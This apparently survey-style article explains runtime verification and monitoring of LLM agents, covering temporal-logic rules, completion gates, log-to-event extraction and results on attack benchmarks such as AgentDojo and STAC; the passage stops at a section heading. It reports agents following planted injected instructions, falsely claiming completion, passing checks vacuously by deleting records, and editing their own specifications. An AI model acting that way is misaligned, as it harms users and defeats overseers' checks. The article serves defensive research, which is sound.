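# Runtime verification of LLM agents and the decision to let a session end

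## What an agent session, a specification and a monitor are

Runtime verification is a branch of computer science in which a program checks a running system against rules written in a formal language. Researchers now apply it to LLM agents, which are large language models connected to tools, such as a shell, a database or a payment system, that work through a task over many steps. The checking program, or monitor, runs outside the language model and reads the record of what the agent has done so far. It can block the next action, halt the run or prevent the agent from finishing. Much of the interest comes from rules about order, such as a company's rule that an identity check must come before a refund, since a check made afterwards is of little use.

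### The agent loop and its trace

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, often called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness executes each requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns a final message. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, traces the tool-using design back to ReAct, a method from 2023.

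Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on its Claude models, includes a short example. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for one file. The model requests a test run, which returns three failures. It reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests, which now pass. Then it writes a short closing message with no tool call, and the loop ends.

Each such step can be logged, and an *event* is one logged step: a tool call with its arguments and result, an approval, or a message. A *session* is one run of the agent, from the user's request to the end of the run, and its *trace* is the ordered list of its events. While the session is running, a monitor has only a *prefix*, the trace so far. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) models a session mathematically as a finite path through states. Each state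 holds the event history, some remembered facts (such as the caller's identity) and some counters (such as the tokens consumed), and each new event moves the session to its next state. The paper's monitor reads a condensed history in which each position holds one agent action and the tool's reply to it, so "next" means the agent's next action, not the tool's reply to the current one.

A monitor can check only what the log records. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes a hypothetical rule that an agent that reads an email must reply to its sender, unless the address is a no-reply one. An agent that reads the email, leaks a password and then replies has satisfied the rule. If the log covers only the reading and sending of emails, the leak never appears in the trace.

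### Two decisions: may this run, may this end

In the plain agent loop, the language model decides when to stop. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the Copilot command-line agent, describes the harness as "purely mechanical" and the model as "the decision-maker for when to stop". The `session.idle` signal always fires when the loop ends and means only that the agent has stopped processing. The `session.task_complete` signal means that the agent considers the task fulfilled, and it fires only if the model explicitly sends it. In the unattended "autopilot" mode, if the loop ends without `session.task_complete`, an automatic message reminds the model that it has not yet marked the task as complete, and the loop restarts. This reminder is a weak check, because the model can satisfy it by claiming that the task is complete.

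*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveys how agent frameworks end a run and finds that several also rely on the model to decide when to stop. In MetaGPT, according to its documentation, the loop runs "until the role thinks it is time to stop". Other frameworks use explicit program state to determine when a run ends. Caps on turns or spending are also common, but the survey classes them as a backstop, not as evidence of completion. With a cap of two turns, for example, Anthropic's test-fixing agent would have stopped before it edited anything.

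A monitor can therefore decide separately whether a proposed action may run and whether the session may end. Commercial harnesses already have a hook for each decision. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* for its coding agent Claude Code lists a `PreToolUse` hook, which runs before a tool call and can block it, and a `Stop` hook, which runs when the model finishes responding. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) treat ending as another action in *MENTOR*, a monitor for agents that work under company manuals. Their agent finishes by calling `done`, and the monitor blocks that call while a required step is outstanding.

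The second decision needs its own check because an agent can go wrong without making a forbidden call. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) points out that an agent may report completion when the state of the service contradicts it, even though every service call succeeded. It proposes taking away the agent's authority to declare completion and having an independent assessment of the service's state determine whether the requested result came about in time. A *completion gate* is a check that must pass before anyone accepts the agent's claim to be finished.

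### Where runtime verification comes from

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines runtime verification as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. It defines a monitor as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". The runtime verification community grew out of a 2001 workshop, according to *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues), although researchers had studied monitoring under other names long before that.

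Runtime verification has its roots in model checking, in which an engineer writes a formal description of a system, called a model (unrelated to a language model), and an algorithm determines whether *all* executions of that description satisfy a property. Runtime verification examines only the execution that the real system is producing. This is much easier, because model checking has to establish that every trace in a set is permitted, whereas a monitor has to establish this for only one trace. Leucker and Schallhart compare the two problems for nondeterministic finite automata, a standard simple machine for describing sets of traces. The first, called inclusion, is PSPACE-complete, and the second, called membership, is NLOGSPACE-complete, which means it can be solved with very little memory.

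The more important difference for agents is that a monitor needs no description of the system it watches. Nobody has a usable formal description of what a large language model will do next. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls whole-system static verification "currently impractical" for pipelines that contain a language model, and recommends runtime verification as a complement. Leucker and Schallhart made a similar argument in 2008 about software services, which they described as autonomous agents acting under contracts and thought almost impossible to analyse before execution.

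The tradeoff is that runtime verification covers only the sessions it checks. A clean verdict on today's session doesn't guarantee one tomorrow, because the same language model may choose different actions on the same request. Strictly defined, runtime verification also only detects violations. Blocking a call is runtime enforcement, which most of the agent monitors discussed here also do. A monitor can also check the same rules *offline*, against stored traces, to grade past sessions rather than control a live one.

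Developers can also check an agent in other ways. A *static check* analyzes the agent's workflow or plan before it runs. A *guardrail classifier* is a trained model that labels a message, an action or a trace as safe or unsafe. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to assess a trace or an answer.

Temporal rules add a precise way to describe sequences. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) starts from attacks in which an instruction planted in an email or web page steers the agent into a harmful series of tool calls, each ordinary on its own. A filter that checks one call at a time has little evidence of such an attack unless somebody writes extra code to track earlier calls.

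### Prohibitions, obligations and the temporal operators

A *specification* is the set of formal rules that a trace must satisfy. A *prohibition* is a rule that a finite prefix of the trace can violate permanently. For example, once an agent has paid a refund to someone whose identity it never verified, no later event can make the session compliant. An *obligation* requires something to happen before the session ends, such as the customer receiving a notice. Computer scientists call a prohibition a safety property, but work on agents uses the term loosely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any temporal-logic formula over an agent's plan, including obligations.

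Prohibitions and obligations correspond fairly closely to the monitor's two decisions. The monitor enforces a prohibition by blocking the call that would break it. An agent usually breaks an obligation by stopping too early rather than by making a call, so the natural time to enforce it is when the agent tries to end the session.

The usual notation for both is linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. Its original version describes infinite traces, which suits an operating system better than a refund request. Agent monitors mostly use the finite-trace version, LTLf. *AgentLTL* takes its rule language from DECLARE, a framework from 2007 that uses LTLf constraints. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give exact definitions for all of the following operators except W, which has a standard definition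 in terms of the others. Each formula is true or false at a particular event of the trace:

- **X p** ("next"): there is a next event, and p holds at it.
- **p U q** ("until"): q holds at this event or a later one, and p holds at every event from this one up to, but not including, the one where q holds.
- **F p** ("eventually"): p holds at this event or at some later one.
- **G p** ("always"): p holds at this event and at every later one, through to the last.
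- **p W q** ("weak until"): either p U q holds, or G p does. If q never comes, p has to hold to the end.

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at its first event.

Finite traces change what some formulas mean. X p is false at the last event whatever p is, because there is no next event. No finite observation can refute F p on an infinite trace, since p might always come later, but in a session that ends, the last event settles whether F p holds. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that G F p, which on an infinite trace means that p keeps recurring forever, means on a finite trace only that p holds at the last event. Someone who wrote G F notify to require a notice after each refund would have required only that the session end with a notice. G(p → F q) still means that whenever p holds, q holds then or later.

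### The refund agent

A customer-service agent, for example, handles refund requests. Its trace can contain four events of interest: *verify* (the customer passed an identity check), *refund* (the agent issued a refund), *notify* (the customer received notice of the refund) and *decline* (the agent refused the request). Three rules govern the agent.

- **Rule A:** (not refund) W verify. There is no refund before identity is verified.
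- **Rule B:** G(refund → F notify). A notice follows every refund.
- **Rule C:** F(refund or decline). The session reaches a decision.

Rule A is a prohibition, and Rules B and C are obligations. Published specifications contain rules similar to Rule A. Barke and Murali list a requirement that the customer be authenticated before an order is retrieved, and Xiao and colleagues mention a policy that requires approval before a refund. If Rule A used U instead of the weak until, W, it would require a verification in every session, even one in which the agent declines straight away because the order does not exist.

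Some short sessions, with the requests and closing messages left out, come out as follows once they have ended:

| Events in order | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| verify, refund, notify | holds | holds | holds |
| refund, verify, notify | broken | holds | holds |
| verify, notify, refund | holds | broken | holds |
| verify, refund, refund, notify | holds | holds | holds |
| none of the four | holds | holds | broken |
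| decline | holds | holds | holds |

The session that runs verify, notify, refund breaks Rule B because the notice came before the refund. If the session were still open, a second notice could satisfy the rule, so a monitor would report Rule B at that point as *temporarily violated*, one of four running verdicts. The session with two refunds and one notice passes because the notice comes after both refunds, which may surprise the rule's author. Similarly, one verification permits refunds to any number of customers. Closing these gaps requires rules that include data, such as which customer is being refunded. Anand and colleagues use such rules in their travel-booking example, where a distance check for Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

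Rule C is needed because of the session with none of the four events. An agent that greets the customer and stops satisfies Rule A, because it issued no refund, and Rule B, because the condition "refund" never came true. An agent that never does anything would therefore satisfy a specification made up of A and B alone. Anand and colleagues ran into the same problem. Their manual requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights on routes under 500 km, and an agent can obey both rules by checking the distance and then quitting. They therefore added an F formula that requires a successful booking before termination. In their travel tests, agents often never booked anything. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which classifies agent failures, calls this premature termination, meaning that the agent stops before it has satisfied the required end conditions.

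The word "successful" in the booking rule also matters. Anand and colleagues use one proposition for a booking call and another for a booking call whose result confirms success. The refund agent needs the same distinction. Rule A should stop an attempted refund before any money moves, but Rule C should count only a refund that the payment system has confirmed. Otherwise, a rejected payment would count as a decision.

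An agent that declines every request satisfies all three rules, as the last row of the table shows, because Rule C requires only that the agent make a decision, not that the decision be fair. To catch unjustified refusals, the specification would need another rule requiring a recorded reason for each *decline*, such as an order outside the return period.

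## Writing the rules a session must satisfy

Under Rule A, one identity check lets the refund agent pay any number of customers, because the rule can't refer to a particular customer. Fixing this takes a richer rule language, and each richer language needs a more detailed log. The log must record arguments for rules about customers and timestamps for rules about deadlines.

### From fixed patterns to time windows

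A filter that inspects one call at a time can refuse a refund above $500. It cannot make a refund wait for an identity check, because that rule concerns two events. The simplest languages that can express it offer a menu of patterns, and the author fills in the events. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, built such a menu into a monitor for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that vendors supply for agents. Four of its patterns have short equivalents in temporal logic:

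- **Absence:** G(not delete_account). The agent never deletes an account.
- **Precedence:** (not refund) W verify. No refund comes before an identity check. This is Rule A.
- **Response:** G(refund → F notify). A notice follows every refund. This is Rule B.
- **Response within k events:** for k = 2, G(refund → X(notify or X notify)). One of the two events after a refund is a notice.

The bounded pattern makes an obligation work much like a prohibition. Once two events have passed without a notice, no later event can make the session satisfy the rule, so a monitor can raise the alarm without waiting for the session to end.

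Now suppose the company wants a fresh identity check for every refund. No combination of the four patterns expresses this. Precedence stops mattering after the first identity check, response only asks for something later, and the bounded pattern covers only k events. Propositional temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) can express it:

G(refund → not X((not verify) U refund))

This formula means that after a refund, an identity check must occur before any other refund. The X skips the current refund, which would otherwise count as the second one. Together, the formula and Rule A require a separate check for each refund. Li and colleagues cover this case with another menu entry, and they let rule authors combine operators freely when no entry fits.

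The fresh check can still be for the wrong person. If the agent verifies Alice, pays Bob and sends Bob a notice, the trace reads verify, refund, notify, and every formula so far is satisfied. First-order temporal logic adds variables and the phrase "for every". With O ("once") meaning that something holds now or held at an earlier event, the rule becomes:

for every customer c: G(refund(c) → O verify(c))

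A rule may say that the agent must verify a customer before refunding that same customer. A propositional formula would need a separate proposition for each customer, and nobody can list the customers in advance. Similarly, the rule "for every order o and amount a: G(refund(o, a) → O approve(o, a))" requires an approval for the same order and amount as the refund, so an agent can't use an approval for $50 to pay out $500.

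Li and colleagues describe a recorded run in which an agent processing dashcam video estimated the camera's motion, used the estimate to mark moving objects, and ran a validator on the finished result. The rules also required the agent to validate the estimate before using it, which it never did. A rule without variables would have trouble telling the two validations apart. For each event that uses a value, VIGIL searches for an earlier event that validated the same value. When Li and colleagues hid argument values from their monitor, the share of violating runs it caught fell from 95.8% to 63.9%.

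Even the first-order rule lets a customer who passed the check at nine in the morning collect a refund at five in the afternoon, if the session stays open. Metric logic attaches a time window to an operator:

for every customer c: G(refund(c) → O[0, 10 min] verify(c))

A rule can include a time limit, such as requiring the agent to have verified the customer no more than ten minutes before the refund. Counting events can't enforce that limit, because ten events may take a second or a day. Metric first-order temporal logic combines variables with time windows, and researchers have also tried it on recorded attacks against agents.

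Future deadlines are harder to handle. The rule "a notice within an hour" can be written as G(refund(c) → F[0, 60 min] notify(c)). A monitor that runs only when a new event arrives will miss a deadline that passes with no new event, so it needs a clock. If the session ends five minutes after the refund without a notice, the finite-trace reading counts the notice as missing, although 55 minutes remain. The rule's author has to decide whether that is the intended meaning.

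### Where the rules come from

The oldest method is to have an expert write the rules. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) does this for a demonstration system in which a weather agent hands greetings and farewells to two other agents. One rule requires that a transfer to the greeting agent lead directly to a greeting and then to a transfer back, which in LTLf is G(to_greeting → X(say_hello and X to_weather)). The paper gives a complete state diagram of the system but argues against enforcing all of it, because a complete diagram often over-specifies an agent, while a few partial rules leave the rest of the behaviour open. None of the ten runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke a rule, but some of the ten runs with a small Llama model in two of the agents did.

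Having experts write rules is slow, and many companies have already written theirs in the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any request. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract those rules. The model may collect only what the prompt states outright. For an airline agent, AgentPex produced 68 rules about the agent's messages and 36 about the order of steps, including a ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The rules stay in English, and LLM judges score each trace against them.

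Sharma and colleagues tested AgentPex on 424 traces from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service that grades an agent on the final state of the database and on what it told the customer. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet traces with a perfect grade, 48 broke at least one procedural rule. Of the 723 violations in Claude's traces, 449 were of a fairly minor rule, the ban on combining a message with a tool call. Skipping a required authentication, which o4-mini did seven times, is more serious.

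The extraction did well in a small manual check on the telecom traces. Annotators reviewed 13 violations, and all were real. Nine of ten extracted rules matched the prompt fully, and the tenth was missing a condition. The rules covered nine of ten passages from the prompt. With only ten rules checked, the true rate of faulty rules could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) tested whether more precise wording makes the judges more reliable. Models received the same temporal rules in loose English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula attached. None of the three reliably improved accuracy across models and rules. A formula is useful mainly because an ordinary program can evaluate it.

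A system prompt also cannot contain what a particular user wants today. Batole, Khomh and Rajan (2026), in *RefineAct*, derive a specification from the user's request before the agent starts. Their example is "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000." A language model first turns the request into a goal with a recipient, an amount, a threshold and a label for the balance check. A second model breaks the goal into steps, each with a precondition and a postcondition:

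1. `check_balance` has no precondition. Afterwards, the balance is known.
2. `transfer_money` requires that the balance be known and that the user confirm the details. Afterwards, the transfer is complete.

A program in Prolog, a logic programming language, then checks each proposed call. If the agent tries to transfer the money before checking the balance, the program blocks the call and returns an instruction to check the balance. When the agent proposes a final answer, the program checks that the last step's postcondition holds.

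On 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools, the share of runs with a safety failure fell from 77% to 39%. Helpfulness rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3, so the agent did not become safer by doing less. Batole and colleagues name unfaithful specifications as the main threat to their results but do not measure how often these occur.

The remaining method is to have a language model translate a plain sentence into a formula, or even into a working monitor. Cohen and Peled did both in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification* (2024). They used past-time temporal logic, whose operators refer only to the current event and earlier ones. Rule A becomes H(refund → O verify), where H ("historically") means "at this event and every earlier one".

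Such formulas are easy to monitor. The program keeps one truth value per subformula from the previous event and computes the new ones from these and the current event:

- O p is true now if p is true now or O p was true before.
- H p is true now if p is true now and H p was true before.

In the trace refund, verify, O verify is false at the refund, so the implication and H are both false. At the identity check, O verify and the implication become true, but H stays false because it was false one event earlier. The violation is therefore permanent. The monitor needs only a few bits of memory, however long the session is.

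GPT-4 translated 28 of 30 test sentences correctly. With the same prompt, GPT-3.5 got 43% right and Google's Gemini 47%. Cohen and Peled then had GPT-4 write complete monitors for 15 sentences and compared each with an established tool on 1,000 random traces. They report that 94.34% of the monitors were accurate, but no whole number of monitors out of 15 gives that percentage, so the figure is hard to interpret. They also had GPT-4 test its own monitors. It judged 11 of the 15 correctly and rejected four that were correct, which wastes time but does no other harm.

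The same difficulty appears in later work on harder material, where the formulas are usually well formed but often don't have the intended meaning. In *LTLGuard* (2026), a model with 12 billion parameters got 31.4% of its translations right unaided, and 67.1% when a grammar ruled out malformed formulas and the prompt included relevant examples. Dantas and colleagues surveyed 38 studies and found none with a semantic error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks.

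*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that models reversed "if" and "then" and dropped half of a two-part requirement. The reversal would turn the refund agent's rule "a refund requires an approval" into "an approval requires a refund". *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which uses 112 requirements from aerospace systems, shows GPT-4o treating "unless" as a plain negation. "No refund unless the customer is verified" might then become G(not verify → not refund). This formula forbids every refund, because no single event is both a refund and an identity check.

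Stronger models probably make fewer of these errors, but they still make some. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 translate the skills' documentation into VIGIL's patterns. The resulting monitor caught 69 of 72 violating runs and raised false alarms on 8 of 80 harmless ones. In one false alarm, the documentation restricted *bulk* calendar changes, but the translation left out "bulk", so the monitor flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

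### When the monitor is right and the specification is wrong

A monitor can evaluate every formula correctly and still pass a bad session. The simplest cause is a specification that omits a requirement, as in the bank example from Batole and colleagues. The user allowed the transfer only if the balance exceeded $1,000, but the derived steps require only that the agent know the balance. With $600 in the account, the agent could check the balance and proceed to the transfer, and only the user's confirmation could prevent it. If the agent correctly declined to transfer the money, the program's check on the final answer would even send that answer back, because the transfer was not complete.

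Vendors' documents have gaps too. Li and colleagues ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skill packages and confirmed 34 violations, some of which they traced to the documentation. One NVIDIA workflow for submitting jobs to a GPU cluster set no limit on retries, so the agent kept resubmitting jobs after failed evaluations. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

A monitor cannot detect a missing requirement using only the specification, so the requirement has to come from another source. Li and colleagues add global rules that apply across skills, and they took one of these rules from a warning in a compiler project's documentation. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) has reviewers search for behaviour that a specification wrongly accepts, and each example they find becomes a test case that the checker must reject. Rules A, B and C accept a session in which the refund agent declines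 every request without giving a reason, so that session would be one such test case.

A specification can also hold vacuously, meaning it holds only because the thing it concerns never occurs. Rule B holds this way in every session without a refund, which is usually fine. But if the payment tool appears in the log as `issue_credit` and the rule's author wrote `refund`, Rule B holds in every session whatever the agent does. VIGIL guards against this during translation by reporting any clause it cannot match to the run's events.

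An agent's own actions can also make a rule vacuously true. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a completion gate for an agent that repairs a company's accounts. The gate required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so the agent could pass by deleting every transaction. The prompt forbade deleting rows, but nothing checked whether the agent had done so. Another gate, meant to catch invented legal citations, built its search pattern from a list of known law reports. A made-up case in an unlisted report didn't match the pattern, so the gate found nothing to reject and passed the document.

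Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 vacuous gates in their own catalogue, all of which had passed review. Reviewers miss them because each condition is correct when read alone. The researchers' remedy is an existence obligation, which requires an item to exist before the gate checks anything else about it. The accounts gate now lists the original transactions and fails if any are missing. Such a requirement can be too strict because legitimate work sometimes removes items, so whoever writes the gate still has to judge how much must remain.

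A vacuity audit checks temporal rules for the same fault. In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) replaces the required response with something impossible and evaluates the rule again on the same trace. For Rule B this gives G(refund → F false), which means "there is never a refund". If a session that satisfied Rule B also satisfies the altered rule, the notice played no part in the result. The session verify, refund, notify satisfies Rule B but fails the altered rule, so its result depended on the notice.

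Bacchiani tested the audit on small reinforcement-learning environments, not on LLM agents. In a taxi simulation, every learned policy satisfied a rule about returning for maintenance by never entering the situation that required it. Bacchiani advises adding test scenarios that force the rule's trigger to occur. For the refund agent, these would be requests that deserve a refund. Without such a request, Rule B would hold in a thousand sessions without ever being tested.

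Finally, the agent may be able to change the specification. A coding agent often has write access to the folder that holds its own tests and rules, and weakening a rule can be easier than satisfying it. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore require a gate that the working agent cannot write to. Philipp goes further in a project where AI agents write formally verified software. People and separate reviewing agents examine each specification, and the environment then blocks the implementing agents from changing the file. An agent that finds a specification unworkable can report the conflict with evidence.

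Philipp tested these protections by planting faults. Two of three edits to frozen specifications got through at first, because the protection covered only some ways of changing a file. All seven vacuous tests also got through, because nothing checked for them. After repairs, the project's checks stopped all of these faults, but the repairs were made with those faults in mind. The protections still run under the same user account as the agents, and Philipp leaves enforcing them from outside that account to future work. Freezing also doesn't correct a specification that was wrong when the reviewers approved it.

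## Turning the agent's log into a trace that can be checked

An agent's log usually records a request to a tool with a name like `issue_credit`, the arguments and, later, a result. The rules are written in terms of events such as *refund* or *verify*, so a separate program has to translate the log entries into those events. If it mislabels an entry, the monitor can reach the wrong verdict.

### From log entry to event

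OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for logging calls to language models, gives an example in which a user asks about the weather in Paris and the model requests a tool call. The raw log entry for the request holds an id, the tool's name (`get_weather`) and the arguments (the location, Paris). A second entry with the same id holds the tool's reply, "rainy, 57°F". The standard makes recording this content optional because it is likely to include personal data. If a company never turns recording on, its log may lack the arguments needed to check a rule about particular customers.

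A monitor that blocks tool calls has to receive each request before the tool runs, through a hook such as Claude Code's `PreToolUse`. The result is available only afterwards. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes a log format that records the two as separate events linked by a shared id. The `preToolUse` event contains the arguments, and the `postToolUse` event contains the result. Checking the refund agent requires both, because Rule A concerns attempted refunds and Rule C concerns confirmed ones.

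A rule can be useless if it counts results when it should count requests, or the reverse. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports an example from Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose Dogwood language sets policies for sequences of tool calls. A rule caps total transfers at $5,000, and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up results, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so all three pass. If it adds up requests, the third brings the total to $6,000, and the monitor denies it.

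Each event also needs a type. Dogwood generates one type per tool from the agent's published list of tools, so the rules and the log use the same names. A rule about all destructive actions needs broader types, and somebody has to decide which tools belong to each. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes a normaliser for logs from different agent frameworks. It gives each event a sequence number, a timestamp, an actor, an action type and typed parameters, and keeps a link to the raw entry.

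Approvals are harder to extract, because a person may give one by typing "yes, go ahead" in the chat or by clicking a button that no tool log covers. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message but not which user request authorised the recipient. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives approval its own field, which holds the approver's identity, the prompt they saw and the time. It recommends a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action.

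Kekatos and colleagues work through a complete extraction in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Their example is chain 395 from STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads up to a harmful last step. The chain has four calls:

| Recorded call | Event for the monitor |
|---|---|
| `search_db` | none |
| `read` | none |
| `confirm_for_deletion` | approval(395), at position 309 |
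| `delete` | destructive(395), at position 310 |

The extraction drops the two read-only calls and all arguments. It keeps the chain's number, so that an approval in one chain cannot count as approval for a deletion in another. The positions give only the order of events, because STAC records no clock times. The rule requires an approval before a destructive action. Here the approval comes first, so the monitor raises no alarm.

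Every STAC chain is an attack, so this is a miss. The call `confirm_for_deletion` counts as an approval because its name contains "confirm", but the agent made that call itself, and neither event shows that a person agreed to anything. Without the calls' arguments, the monitor also can't check whether the approval and the deletion concern the same item.

### Five rules on recorded attacks

The study by Kekatos and colleagues applies five rules of this form, each requiring an earlier approval for one type of risky action. The types are destructive actions, removal of a protection (such as unlocking something), payments, sending data out, and changing a device or its settings. The paper calls the rules obligations, but in the terms used here they are prohibitions, because no later event can repair an unapproved deletion. The first is:

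for every a: G(destructive(a) → O approved(a))

The researchers replayed existing agent recordings through MonPoly, an established monitor for metric first-order logic, rather than running an agent themselves. Besides STAC, they used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads, and R-Judge, a set of agent records labelled safe or unsafe. The AgentDojo figures below are for GPT-4o with no defence.

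| Recordings | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, benign runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

A company could not use these rules to block actions, because the monitor would interrupt more than a quarter of ordinary sessions. With only 123 benign runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 22% to 38%. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the rules to pick out sessions for human review. The rules do poorly on R-Judge because they check only types of action, while most of its unsafe records are harmful because of what the text says, such as bad advice or a leaked secret.

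Two other monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same number of STAC chains as MonPoly. But all three read the same extracted events, so their agreement cannot reveal a mislabelled tool. The researchers assigned types to tools by looking for keywords in their names. The keyword `ack`, meant for acknowledgements, also matched `invite_user_to_slack`, so 595 calls in the Slack tasks counted as approvals, and each one switched off every rule for the rest of its run. After the researchers corrected the keyword and stopped counting read-only tools as approvals, detection in the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%.

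The corrected keywords gave the right main type for 47 of the 54 tools that the researchers labelled by hand. Using the hand-made labels instead raised detection on AgentDojo from 70.1% to 79.9%. It also raised the share of benign runs flagged from 29.3% to 43.9%, because the more accurate labels identified more legitimate actions as risky.

The problem is clearest in AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs, because the attacker and the customer both want the agent to pay someone. In the travel tasks, which involve few payments or messages, the figures were 16.5% and 11.1%.

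An alarm is most useful before the harm occurs. In 1,012 of the 1,931 successful attacks (52.4%), a rule fired before the final harmful call, with a median lead of one call. In another 342 (17.7%), a rule fired only at that call, which is still early enough if the monitor reads the request before the tool runs. No rule fired in the remaining 577. The early alarms are weaker evidence than they seem because the rules fire on any payment or outgoing message, including those the user wanted. On STAC, only 57 chains produced an alarm before the last step.

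### Why the history rules ignored history

All five rules refer to the past, but on AgentDojo the past made no difference to any verdict. None of its 6,899 GPT-4o runs contains an approval event, so "O approved(a)" is always false, and the rule for destructive actions becomes:

for every a: G(destructive(a) → false)

This is equivalent to "never take a destructive action". The other four rules reduce in the same way, and together they amount to a list of forbidden types of action. A filter with no memory could reach the same verdicts by applying that list.

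Better extraction would not help, because an AgentDojo run contains only one user message, the task at the start, so nobody has a chance to approve anything after that. STAC has several user turns per chain, and under a strict definition, users' messages contain permission-like language in 39 chains. That language could matter only if it came before the harmful step, and it does so in only three of them.

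Kekatos and colleagues then looked for approvals in τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. Its policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking or an order. In 1,039 of its 1,980 recordings (52.5%), the customer gives permission before the change, so approvals are easy enough to record when someone is there to give them. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it cannot show how many attacks the rules would catch.

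None of the three attack collections has timestamps, so the researchers wrote their own logs to test time limits. In one, a rule allows an export only if somebody consented within the past 24 hours. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after the consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours. This confirms that the logic can express the limit, but it doesn't show how often real agents break one.

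### What each recorded field adds

Some history does survive in the recordings, and it makes the rules more precise. Consider two AgentDojo banking runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money. In the first, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, the lookup shows earlier dealings with that supplier, and the money goes to the supplier's account. In the second, the inbox holds a planted instruction, and the money goes to an account that appears nowhere except in that email. A rule about the payee can separate them:

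for every payee p: G(transfer(p) → O known_payee(p))

This rule treats a payee as known if the account appeared earlier in the account data as a sender or recipient. It flagged 24.0% of benign banking runs, compared with 44.0% for the general payment rule, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for email recipients reduced false alarms in the office tasks from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

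The first improvement is based on only 25 benign runs, so the researchers pooled recordings from many models. The payee rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 benign banking runs, and the email rule removed 37 in 1,376 office runs. Neither rule could have added false alarms, because each fires only where the general rule already does.

To find out which parts of a log matter, Kekatos and colleagues hid fields from the banking recordings and restored them one at a time:

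| The log records | Rule the monitor can check | Attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the action | no risky actions | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| also the recipient | only known payees | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| also a reliable origin | only payees from a real lookup | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| also approvals | only approved payments | no data | no data |
| also time and state | only recent approvals | no data | no data |

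The last two rows are empty because none of the 1,545 banking runs contains an approval or a timestamp. The researchers therefore propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for every event. They name the fields without defining each one. For the refund agent, an event might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | 14:02:11 |
| `actor` | the refund agent |
| `tool` | `issue_credit` |
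| `action` | payment |
| `object` | order 1182 |
| `recipient` | Alice's account |
| `source` | the order database, where the agent found the account |
| `approval_id` | the supervisor's approval of this refund |
| `session_id` | the current session |
| `state_before` | order paid |
| `state_after` | order refunded |
| `trust_domain` | internal system |

With these fields, a monitor could check that the approval belongs to this order and is recent. The list has no field for the amount, so to enforce a rule that ties an approval to a sum of money, the monitor would have to get the sum from the approval record. The list also lacks the id that links a request to its result. The paper argues that the harness has every field available when it calls a tool, but `state_after` is known only after the tool returns, so a monitor cannot use it to block that call.

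*When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that more detailed logs can also expose private records and credentials to developers and auditors who do not need them. It recommends limits on access and on how long a company keeps the data.

### Whether the recorded origin can be trusted

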